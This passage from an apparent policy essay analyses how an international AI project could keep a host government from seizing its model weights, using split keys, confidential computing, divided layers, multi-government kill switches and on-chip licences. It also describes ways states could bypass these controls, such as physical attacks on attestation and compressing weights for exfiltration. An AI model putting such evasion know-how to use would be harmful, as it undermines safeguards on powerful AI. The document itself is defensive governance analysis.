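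The record also includes only the breaches that people noticed. In 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption on the UN's internal video conferences in New York without anyone entering the building. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that states can store data on their own territory and protect the site themselves, whereas international organisations have no territory and depend to some extent on the host state to protect them and not to interfere. A host state could secretly copy an AI model's weights while still appearing to respect the project's immunity.

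Immunity is also weak in war. The judges in the UNRWA case said the duty to respect UN premises applies throughout a conflict. They also cited the Secretary-General's count of 366 UN employees killed in Gaza between October 2023 and August 2025, and UN reports of numerous attacks on school buildings and health facilities. In a war, the host state may not control the site, and the enemy may not believe the site is neutral. If one side suspected a data centre of helping the other, the data centre would have little claim to be treated like a school.

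A project can reasonably expect immunity to protect it from most creditors, regulators and ambitious local prosecutors. Without immunity, it would face these threats far more often than seizure by soldiers. It should expect much less protection when the head of government has decided to take the weights, or when a foreign supplier refuses to do business with it.

### A ruling after the weights have been copied

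The ECB waited 1,625 days after the search for a judgment. A host with access to readable weights could copy a very large model in minutes over a fast connection and run it the same day if it had suitable chips.

A court ruling that comes after a seizure protects documents better than model weights. Police want documents for use in a trial, which is slow and public, and a judge who learns that they were taken unlawfully may be able to exclude them. A government could use a model immediately and in secret. It could also train a second model on the first one's answers, and an order to delete the first would leave the second in place unless the judges included it. Nobody knows how to prove that a government has kept no copy, because inspectors can watch it wipe one drive but can't establish that there isn't another.

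Faster procedures exist. The International Court of Justice took about nine months to give an opinion that both sides had to accept when Malaysia and the UN disagreed in the 1990s over the immunity of Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert whom companies were suing for defamation. In disputes between states, the court can order temporary measures much sooner. On 2 March 1999, Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the court issued an order the next day. Arizona executed him that evening. In 2001, the court confirmed that such orders are binding.

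An AI treaty could build on this by letting any member state complain directly to a standing panel, which would rule within days. This procedure might well stop a host that was acting on doubtful legal advice or whose ministers disagreed, because opponents of the seizure could cite a ruling before the seizure was complete. It would not stop a host that had planned to finish copying before anyone could file a complaint.

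A judgment can have some use even years after a seizure. It can establish that the state was in the wrong, which makes it easier for other governments to justify countermeasures and harder for companies to claim that they bought access to the model in good faith. The organisation might recover its buildings and machines or win compensation, and a later government might welcome a reason to reverse course. But a judgment can't restore the project's exclusive control of the model. By then the model would be obsolete, and what the seizing state had already done with it would matter far more.

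UNRWA protected one of its most valuable possessions, the family records of Palestinian refugees since 1948, by moving and copying them rather than relying on immunity. Its head, Philippe Lazzarini, said in January 2025 that employees had brought thousands of files from Gaza and the West Bank to safety and digitised them (Bernama, 2025). The New Arab's *UNRWA secretly rescued Nakba archive from Gaza amid Israeli bombardment* (2026) describes a months-long covert operation in which the agency moved millions of documents from Gaza and Jerusalem to Jordan.

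UNRWA feared that someone would destroy or confiscate its records, and a copy in another country solves that problem. An AI project could save its weights from destruction in the same way, but a copy abroad would not stop the host state from using the copy it had. To prevent that, the project would have to encrypt everything the host could reach, with keys that people in other countries held.

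## Dividing custody of the model weights

Encrypting a model's weights is easier than deciding who should keep the key. A standard cipher such as AES-256 turns the weights into a file that nobody can run without the key, which is only 32 bytes long however large the model is. The project can keep a copy of the encrypted file in every member country, since a host that seizes one gains nothing without the key. But a country that has the whole key can decrypt and run the model. If every country gets a copy of the key, a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. If the project instead splits the key into nine pieces and requires all nine, any one government can make the model unusable by losing its piece or refusing to produce it.

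### How to split a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method needs only one number per scientist.

Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a random curve whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret, and gives each holder a different point on it. Any *k* holders, where *k* is called the threshold, can then reconstruct the curve and read off the secret.

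Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

*q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11)

At *x* = 1 the value is 10. At *x* = 2 it is 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and at *x* = 3 it is 16, which is 5. The shares are therefore (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). The first two holders can together calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the value at *x* = 1 to get the value at *x* = 0, 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret.

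The first holder alone learns nothing. A line through (1, 10) could start from a secret of 0 with slope 10, from 1 with slope 9, and so on, with exactly one line for each of the eleven possible secrets, all equally likely. No future computer, however powerful, could narrow them down. The cipher that encrypts the weights has not been proven secure in this way, although no published attack comes close to breaking AES-256. Real schemes work the same way as this example but replace 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

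### Six shares out of nine

In MacAskill's plan, each of the nine founding members would hold a part, and they could unlock the model only if two-thirds of them agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, suggests Shamir's method in a footnote. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible".

Each founder would need to hold exactly one share. If shares were proportional to votes, the United States would hold 78 percent of them (52 of the founders' 67 percentage points of the vote) and could unlock the model alone.

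With one share each, a seizing member starts with its own and needs five of the other eight. Suppose it can obtain any particular share, by theft, bribery or threats, with a probability of 10 percent, and that success with one country makes no difference to its chances with the next. The probability of getting at least five is

Σ C(8, *j*) × 0.1<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.9<sup>8−*j*</sup>, for *j* from 5 to 8, ≈ 0.0004

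or about 0.04 percent.

That reassuring figure depends almost entirely on the countries deciding independently. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States and rely on it for their defence. If those four hand over their shares together, Washington has five and needs only one more, from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. The chance of getting it is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34 percent. Even if the chance that the four allies yield is only 10 percent, the overall risk is 3.4 percent, about eighty times the first figure.

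A higher threshold makes seizure harder, but it also makes the members more likely to lose a model they are entitled to use. The last column below assumes that each of the nine shares has a 10 percent chance of being missing when the members want it, because someone has lost, destroyed or withheld it.

| Shares needed | Seizure succeeds, holders independent | Seizure succeeds once four allies have yielded | Members lose lawful access |
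|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.5% | 100% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.04% | 34% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.002% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 of 9 | less than 0.0001% | 0.4% | 23% |

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the 10 percent used here is only a convenient number. In the table, raising the threshold from six shares to seven would cut the danger from a bloc of allies by a factor of more than six, but with a one-in-twenty chance of locking everyone out. Shamir saw the same tension among "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and pointed out that the right threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it.

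Several founders could also refuse together. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could withhold four shares, leaving five, one too few to unlock the model. This would lock the United States out of a model it had largely paid for. If the founders split along the same lines after a seizure, neither side could unlock the stored model, because the American side would still be one share short and the other side would be two short.

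The plan works best if the other eight members keep cooperating. They then have more shares than they need, so they can decrypt their own copies and continue working, using whatever chips they have, while the seizing state has a file it can't read.

### Weights in use

All of this protects a model in storage. To answer a question, though, chips have to compute with the actual weights, so some machine must have them in readable form. When six governments unlock the model for a data centre in Texas, whoever controls the machines there gets a chance to copy it.

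The newest model is the most exposed, because the contractor's machines hold the finished weights before anyone encrypts them. An American contractor under a government order could give the founders a correctly encrypted file and keep an unencrypted copy.

A project can slow the copying of weights over a network by limiting the data centre's outgoing bandwidth, since the text that a model writes needs very little. At one megabit per second, a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 185 days to transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress the weights to about one bit per parameter and repair the damage by retraining, which would cut the time to less than 12 days. A slow connection hinders hackers and spies, but it doesn't stop a host state whose officials can enter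 the building and remove the drives.

Even without such access, the weights of a model that serves the public may leak. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect weights, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Nevo contrasted this with cryptographic keys, which people can use 100 million times without revealing them.

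Split keys are therefore most useful for models that nobody is running, such as backups, older versions, or a finished model the members consider too dangerous to release. For a model in daily use, engineers can try to hide the weights from the people who operate the machines, divide them among operators so that none has them all, or run the model without assembling the weights in one place.

### Hiding the weights from the operator

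Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's machine without the machine's owner being able to see inside the program. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. It also produces a signed report, called an attestation, of which software it has loaded. Key holders in six countries could check that report remotely and send their shares of the decryption key only to a machine running the program they had agreed on. That program would rebuild the key in protected memory, decrypt the weights there and answer questions, while the operator saw only encrypted traffic.

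Confidential computing used to be slow or impossible for large models, but the slowdown is now small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer Blackwell chips by running the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost 1 to 3 percent when answering questions, and badly configured ones lost 30 to 40 percent. The loss was 10 to 13 percent when training on eight chips, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another.

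Those figures cover a single server, whereas a leading model trains on many thousands of chips. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. They also assumed that the system was secure. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business.

Whether the protection is good enough depends on who makes the chips. Researchers from IBM and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct how Nvidia's version works and found most of it closed to outsiders (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip's attestations depend on that key. Nvidia also signs the low-level software that controls the chip. The system also needs a protected central processor, usually from Intel or AMD, so all three main suppliers are American.

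A foreign government checking an attestation therefore trusts Nvidia's word that the chip is genuine and its software works as claimed. In principle, the United States could order the company to sign altered software, or to falsely certify that a machine protects its contents. It is unclear whether American courts would allow this. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the lock on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

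The seizing state would also have physical access to the machines. SecurityWeek describes research in which people with physical access to a server defeated the latest protections from Intel and AMD and undermined Nvidia's attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such attackers. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's system is likewise not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, or to keep a machine running if the operator wants to stop it.

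These weaknesses matter more if the host is the United States than if it is, say, the Netherlands. If the Netherlands seized a data centre, it would have the machines but no power over Nvidia, and its engineers would have to develop a physical attack on their own. The United States would also have legal power over the manufacturers and some of the world's best laboratories for taking chips apart. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the country that MacAskill's plan is chiefly meant to restrain. It is still worth using, although it reduces performance by a few percent, because it stops ordinary employees and hackers and forces even a capable state to do some difficult work before it can copy the weights.

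Better hardware could help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a sealed box containing the AI chip and a separate security processor that all parties trust, which would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The paper suggests that a first version might take only a couple of years, because the security processor could sit next to existing AI chips. Several countries would have to inspect the design and the factory, since anyone who planted a hidden flaw would gain a great deal from it.

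### Dividing the layers between countries

A project can split a model's layers between countries when running it as well as when training it. The first third of the layers might be in Canada, the middle in the Netherlands and the rest in Japan, with each site passing a long list of numbers to the next.

Cunningham (2026) tested a simple version of divided custody in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. A local computer ran the first two and last two layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, and a rented machine ran the 28 in between. The round trip between them took a signal about 80 milliseconds. Together they produced about 9 tokens a second, roughly as fast as most people read. A model with 12 billion parameters was nearly as fast, because most of the time was spent waiting for the network.

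The amount of data is manageable even for much larger models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, passes 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, from layer to layer for each token. A 100-gigabit line could carry the data for about 380,000 tokens a second. A divided data centre could therefore serve many people at once, but each would get slow responses, because every new token has to travel around all the countries before the next can start. That would be a serious handicap for AI agents, which may write a million tokens on one task. This takes about 35 hours at 8 tokens a second, compared with less than three at 100 tokens a second.

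The amount of protection the division gives is less certain. A state that seized half the layers would not have a working model, but it could train replacements for the rest, which should be much cheaper than training a whole model from scratch. If it had recorded the numbers that crossed its border, it would also have millions of examples of what the missing layers received and returned. Nobody appears to have measured how long this retraining would take for a leading model. It would be harder if each country held a smaller portion of the layers, so MacAskill's plan to put half the compute in the United States is poorly suited to this method.

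The hosts could also spy on users. In Cunningham's tests, an attacker who saw only the intermediate numbers could recover about 59 percent of the tokens when the user's own machine ran the first two layers, and about 35 percent when it ran the first eight.

Governments might also object to dividing the weights, because rules tied to one jurisdiction lose much of their force when each site runs only a fragment of the model, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out. A Dutch inspector with access only to the middle third of the weights could not tell whether someone was using the model to design a weapon.

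### Computing on the shares

In the most ambitious approach, several sites each keep a share of every weight and run the model's calculations on the shares, so the weights are never put together.

The toy case shows why this is possible. If each of the three holders doubles its share, the shares become (1, 9), (2, 4) and (3, 10). Any two of these give 3, which is 14 modulo 11, so the holders have doubled the secret without any of them knowing it. They can add two shared secrets just as easily. But they have to exchange messages to multiply two secrets or to find out which is larger, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

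The exchanges make the method extremely slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, reports that PUMA, the first such system to run a model with 7 billion parameters, needed about five minutes for each token. At that rate, an answer of a thousand tokens would take about three and a half days. The survey adds that researchers have tested most systems only on much smaller models.

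Newer systems are faster. Using two servers with one modern GPU each, *FuseFSS* (2026) processed 128 tokens through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in 1.07 seconds, while the servers exchanged 0.78 gigabytes of data. The larger GPT-Neo, from 2021, took 5.1 seconds and 3.9 gigabytes. Each GPT-Neo run also used up about 66 gigabytes of key material that somebody had to prepare beforehand.

Distance would make this much worse. For BERT-base, another small model, the *FuseFSS* calculation took 1.15 seconds with the servers side by side, and a projected 9.9 seconds over a network with a delay of four milliseconds. The delay between Europe and North America is many times longer. Even on a single laptop, where no messages had to travel between machines, *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a slowdown of 50 to 200 times for small non-language neural networks.

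The usual security proofs also assume that the servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares. If the United States and Britain ran the two *FuseFSS* servers, they could break that assumption by combining theirs. More servers and stronger protocols reduce that risk but slow the computation further. For now, computing on shares might suit a few short and very sensitive calculations. It can't run a leading model at a useful speed, let alone train one, and Chrapek and colleagues conclude that protected hardware is the only practical choice.

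### Key ceremonies and safe-deposit boxes

Whichever method protects the running model, somebody has to keep the shares. The internet's address system has relied on scattered key holders since 2010. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names, certifies the top level of that system with a master key, which is stored in tamper-resistant devices in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites to use the key in a ceremony that ICANN broadcasts online.

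The volunteers come from many countries. Seven are assigned to each site, and at least three of them must open safe-deposit boxes containing the smartcards for switching on the device. Another seven people hold parts of a backup key, and any five of them could help restore the master key if the devices failed.

Practical problems have tested the arrangement. In February 2020 a safe at El Segundo would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. Two months later the pandemic kept volunteers at home, so some of them sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff also prepared nine months of signatures in case nobody could travel.

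ICANN's experience shows that people in many countries can look after a shared key for years without losing it. But the ceremonies protect against mistakes and dishonest insiders, not against the US government. The devices and the smartcards are in the United States, so the government could probably break the locks and use them without the volunteers. An AI project would have to keep the shares themselves abroad, not just the physical keys to storage at home.

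The messaging service Telegram says it divides custody of its users' data in a similar way. Its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so its servers can read them. According to its published explanation, different legal entities in different jurisdictions control its data centres, and it splits the decryption keys and never stores them with the data they protect. A government that wanted a user's messages would therefore need court orders from several countries. Outsiders have not been able to check this, because Telegram does not publish its server software. The servers must bring the keys and the data together whenever a user opens an old chat on a new phone, and a running AI model has the same weakness.

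In August 2024 French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, at an airport near Paris. Prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes committed through the service and of refusing to cooperate with investigators, and a judge barred him from leaving France. A month later Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Durov said this was largely a clarification of existing policy. There is no sign that France obtained the keys to anyone's messages. But dividing keys between jurisdictions is of limited use if a single person can order the company to combine them and could be arrested while travelling.

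### Governments or individuals

A project could entrust its shares to governments or to named individuals. Governments can guard a share well and, unlike individuals, can't be arrested for refusing to hand it over. But a government may trade its share for something it wants more, such as military protection or lower tariffs, and its position can change after an election. A threat that makes one ally give up its share may also work on others, as in the case of the four allies that yield together.

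Individuals who hold a share may refuse when their governments would not, but they are much easier to frighten. China's treatment of the founders of Manus shows what can happen to people who accept an invitation home, and a holder with relatives in the seizing country is vulnerable even without travelling there. The law can also compel holders to cooperate. In Britain, police with the right authorisation can order a person to surrender an encryption key, and refusal can bring two years in prison, or five in a national security case. A British judge who held a share would therefore be a check on the British government only while willing to risk prison.

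Combining the two may work better. Each country could split its share again among, for example, five people, one each at its foreign ministry, supreme court, parliament, central bank and national laboratory. Three of the five would have to cooperate to release the share, so a foreign president could not get it by pressuring the prime minister alone. The device that stores each piece could also notify the other countries of a request at once and wait three days before releasing the piece. This delay causes little trouble if the members unlock a model only a few times a year. If servers need permission every time they restart, holders will soon automate their approval, and a request from a seized data centre would be approved like any other.

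As a last resort, holders under threat can destroy their shares. Once four of the nine are gone, nobody can ever unlock the stored weights. A holder who has destroyed a share has nothing left to surrender, although a government may not believe that.

### Lost shares and departing members

Shamir's scheme makes it easy to add or replace shares. In the toy case, the holders could create a fourth share on the same line, (4, 8), without changing the other three. If they suspect that someone has stolen a share, they can choose a new line with the same secret, such as 7 + 5*x*, and replace all three. The new shares are (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0). A thief who has the old (1, 10) and later steals the new (2, 6) will combine them and get 3 instead of 7. If the holders replace the shares regularly, a thief must collect enough shares from the same set.

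But the old shares still work with one another, so every holder has to delete them. A country that leaves the project can secretly keep its share and its copy of the encrypted file. If enough countries did this, they could combine their shares to open an old version of the model without the remaining members. The project can encrypt its next model with a new key, but it can't recall copies of the last one.

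Whoever is in charge of replacing keys also gains power. MacAskill's draft treaty does not list issuing new keys among the decisions that need the founders' broad consent, so the United States could probably use its majority to order a new set of shares for the next model and keep six of them. Key management belongs on that list, as waivers of immunity do. The members should also generate each key jointly, using known methods in which every country contributes a random part and no machine ever holds the whole key.

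### Retraining without the weights

Even if the state takes the data centres, the other members withhold their key shares and the files stay encrypted, the state can still download the best model whose weights are public and start from there, so encryption denies it only the difference between that model and the project's own.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

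These estimates probably understate what the weights are worth, because leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The gap would also grow if MacAskill's project were created, because its members would need permission to train models using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside it. Open models might then be years behind, and a state that seized the project would have to do far more of the work itself.

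A state that has kept the project's engineers, code and data can train a new model faster than an outside competitor can. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not to the final training of the models it released. Engineers who already know the results would not need to repeat the experiments. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about four months on 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, or less than a month on half a million. A run ten times larger would take ten times as long, and the engineers would need further weeks to refine and test the model.

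The state may need only a few months to train an equivalent model if the engineers stay, but the delay could be much longer if they refuse to cooperate. It might not even have to start from the beginning, because laboratories regularly save copies of a model during training, and a in-progress successor on the seized machines could already be better than the model whose weights were withheld. The project can encrypt those copies too, but the state would still have the chips.

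## Shut-off keys held by several governments

Other governments would need a way to shut down the machines to keep a state that seized the chips from running or training other models on them. But shutting down the machines doesn't protect the weights, because the state can take any readable copy to a data centre that nobody else can shut down. The two safeguards therefore work best together, with split keys for a stored model and shut-off keys for one in daily use.

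### The arithmetic of Bostrom's scheme

Bostrom suggests giving each of *M* countries a cryptographic key, which it uses to periodically send a signed message to the project's data centres in the United States. The data centres run only while they receive messages from at least *N* countries. A country that objects to what the United States is doing can stop sending its messages. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. The United States could block an ordinary stop command by cutting the cable, but under this scheme doing so would also block the messages that keep the machines on.

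If *h* countries go silent, *M* − *h* messages arrive, so the data centre stops when

*M* − *h* < *N*, or equivalently when *h* ≥ *M* − *N* + 1

Bostrom does not want any single foreign country to be able to stop the project, and gives the example of letting any two-thirds of the key holders stop it. Suppose the holders are the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan, including the host, the United States. If a data centre needs messages from *N* holders to keep running, any 9 − *N* + 1 holders can stop it by withholding theirs. Two-thirds of nine is six, so *N* would be 4, and the United States would need only three allies to keep a seized data centre running. With *N* = 6, any four countries could stop it, and the United States would need five allies, so the support of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would not be enough.

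| Messages needed (*N* of 9) | Countries that can halt the site | Allies a host needs to keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 |

Requiring six countries to agree before anything stops sounds cautious, but it makes seizure much easier than requiring four.

The host also has to keep its allies' cooperation. A government that signs a message under pressure can refuse to sign the next one, whereas it could not take back its share of a decryption key once it had given it up. But if the host steals a country's signing key, it can sign messages as that country for as long as the chips accept the key.

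If the same keys covered every site, with *N* = 6, a host and three accomplices could seize one data centre and shut down all the others by withholding their four messages. Each site therefore needs its own threshold. At a Dutch site with *N* = 4, for example, the United States would need five accomplices to stop the machines.

### A switch for every leader

MacAskill's plan for Forethought guards against seizure by the United States by giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres. The plan doesn't specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, the arrangement is equivalent to *N* = 9, and a host would have to win over the other eight members.

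Giving each of the eight governments a key that works alone would also let any of them stop the project for reasons of its own, such as a trade dispute or a change of government. If each had a 2 percent chance of doing so each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or about 15 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but the risk grows with every government that gets a key.

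MacAskill concedes in a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another edition of the plan, that the United States plausibly would not accept this. He offers a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. No single member could then stop the whole project. But if ownership matched the founders' investments, the United States would own 78 percent of the founders' chips and would keep them after the others destroyed theirs. A government might also hesitate to destroy billions of dollars' worth of its own hardware on a suspicion.

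### How a chip could wait for permission

The simplest place for a shut-off switch is the power supply. Four of the eight proposed international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. This works while the operator respects the agreement, but after a seizure the host state can turn the power back on, so the switch has to be inside the chips.

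The most detailed public design is in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025). Thousands of small "security blocks" would sit throughout each chip, each controlling a function the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever is authorising the chip, who signs it and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation the chip performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the function it controls. An old licence cannot be reused because the next random number will be different. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100.

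This design has one authoriser. Petrie mentions requiring several parties to cooperate in using the signing key, but leaves approval by several independent governments to future work. The cryptography is probably not the main obstacle, because known methods, related to secret sharing, let a set number of holders produce one ordinary signature together without any of them having the whole key. The chip would check that signature like any other.

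Bostrom's periodic messages also require the chip to measure how much time has passed without relying on a clock that the host controls. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the security of digital clocks, notes that existing trusted timing services inside secure processors lack a secure way to synchronise with the outside world. Petrie avoids much of this problem by counting operations instead of hours. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same idea as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. A host could make a week's allowance last two weeks by running the chips at half speed, but it would get no more computing out of them.

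However, a host state that seized the data centre could keep running the chips until any unused allowance ran out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier design in which chips would ideally store several licences so that work is not interrupted. Under that design, the state could use all the stored licences before the machines stopped.

### Who makes the lock

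A host that has the chips, good laboratories and enough time may be able to defeat such checks. Petrie's main concern is a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars. A state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds is a harder case, which Petrie calls the "ambitious" threat model.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that even a powerful state could not economically attack thousands of chips one at a time, and that a flaw planted during design or manufacture is the more serious danger. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. Such hardware would deter a state that wanted to cheat secretly, but not a host that has sent in soldiers, since it is no longer trying to hide what it is doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025)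 states that evidence of tampering is enough for verifying what a chip has done, but that controlling what it does in future requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get around the check.

The host must also be unable to order the manufacturer to build in a backdoor. The United States, the most likely host, fails this condition because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers one remedy, based on sealed processors that would sit beside an AI chip and control what it may run. Two rival blocs could each supply one of the processors in a device, which would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching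 a batch containing 1,000 sabotaged devices.

South Korea, one of MacAskill's founding countries, could make part of the lock. Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Petrie suggests putting some security blocks inside the memory stacks, where they would be hard to reach. An American order to Nvidia would not cover a block that a Korean company had designed and built. However, the third supplier, Micron, is American and could offer memory without one.

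None of this exists yet. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to working. Requiring several parties to approve training runs is in the lowest category, "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who should sign or what happens when a signatory doesn't answer. Off-switches in chips are one category higher but still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also expects strong physical security to take several years, and concedes that states able to make chips could gradually leave such a system by making them without the locks.

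Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also opposes building kill switches into them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

### American bombs on allied airfields

Governments have used locks before to keep a host country from seizing something dangerous. In the 1950s the United States began to station nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. The weapons were supposed to stay in American custody, but a group from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in late 1960 and found that this custody could be weak. At a German base, a single American soldier with a rifle was guarding German fighter-bombers that were on alert and loaded with American nuclear bombs. Harold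 Agnew, a Los Alamos weapons physicist traveling with the group, asked the soldier what he would do if a pilot tried to take off, and learned that nobody had told him what to do.

The committee pressed for a technical remedy, and Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, was already working on one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, later known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO. The forces holding a weapon could not arm it without a code. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that the locks would give some protection against deranged individuals and deter unauthorised use by troops who held the weapons in a crisis. The first models were electromechanical combination locks. Later ones were built deep into the weapon, and some disabled it after too many wrong codes.

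Britain had a different arrangement for the 60 American Thor missiles it hosted until 1963. British crews operated the missiles, American officers controlled the warheads, and a launch needed a key from each side. In Bostrom's terms, *M* and *N* were both two, so either government could prevent a launch. Italy and Turkey hosted Jupiter missiles on similar terms. But both keys were on the host's territory, so a determined host could have taken the American one by force, which is harder to do with a code that stays in another country.

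No host country is known to have tried to use a nuclear weapon kept on its territory, so the locks have never been tested against such an attempt. They may have mattered after a failed coup in July 2016, when the Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. Analysts believed the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs there. Ukraine had several years in which to try to bypass the controls on the roughly 1,900 strategic warheads it inherited when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine's engineers had built some of the missiles, but the last warheads left the country in 1996, and outsiders never learned how long it would have taken to make them usable without Moscow.

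The precedent is encouraging for a project that puts American chips in the Gulf, for example. As with the bombs, the host would have the hardware, but another country would have designed the lock and would hold the code. The precedent is much less encouraging for MacAskill's project, where the country that might seize the project both hosts it and designs the chips. A bomb is also switched off almost all the time, so locking it barely inconveniences its owner, whereas a data centre is useful only while it runs.

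### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that TSMC and its supplier ASML could disable TSMC's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. American officials had asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen to the machines in an attack. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely, and the Dutch government simulated an invasion to assess the risks. The machines, which run all day, use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on a chip. Each is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million.

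Neither company has publicly explained how the shutdown works, and nobody has used it against an invader, so how long it would last is unknown. Even without it, the machines would be hard to keep running because they need regular maintenance and spare parts from ASML. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would make its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. The remote switch mainly makes the stoppage immediate. An AI chip, however, can run for years without its manufacturer's help, so stopping it would depend almost entirely on its lock.

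ASML and TSMC both want to keep the machines from an outside army. If the home state seized an AI project, however, the company operating the data centre might be under orders to help.

Remote locks have worked against an occupying force on a much smaller scale. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely. The people holding the machines were apparently looking for someone who could bypass the lock, and could still sell them for parts.

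### How long the machines would stay off

A host state that seized the project could try to defeat the locks, persuade enough allies to resume signing, or move the model to chips without locks. The switch would delay the host only as long as the fastest of these takes.

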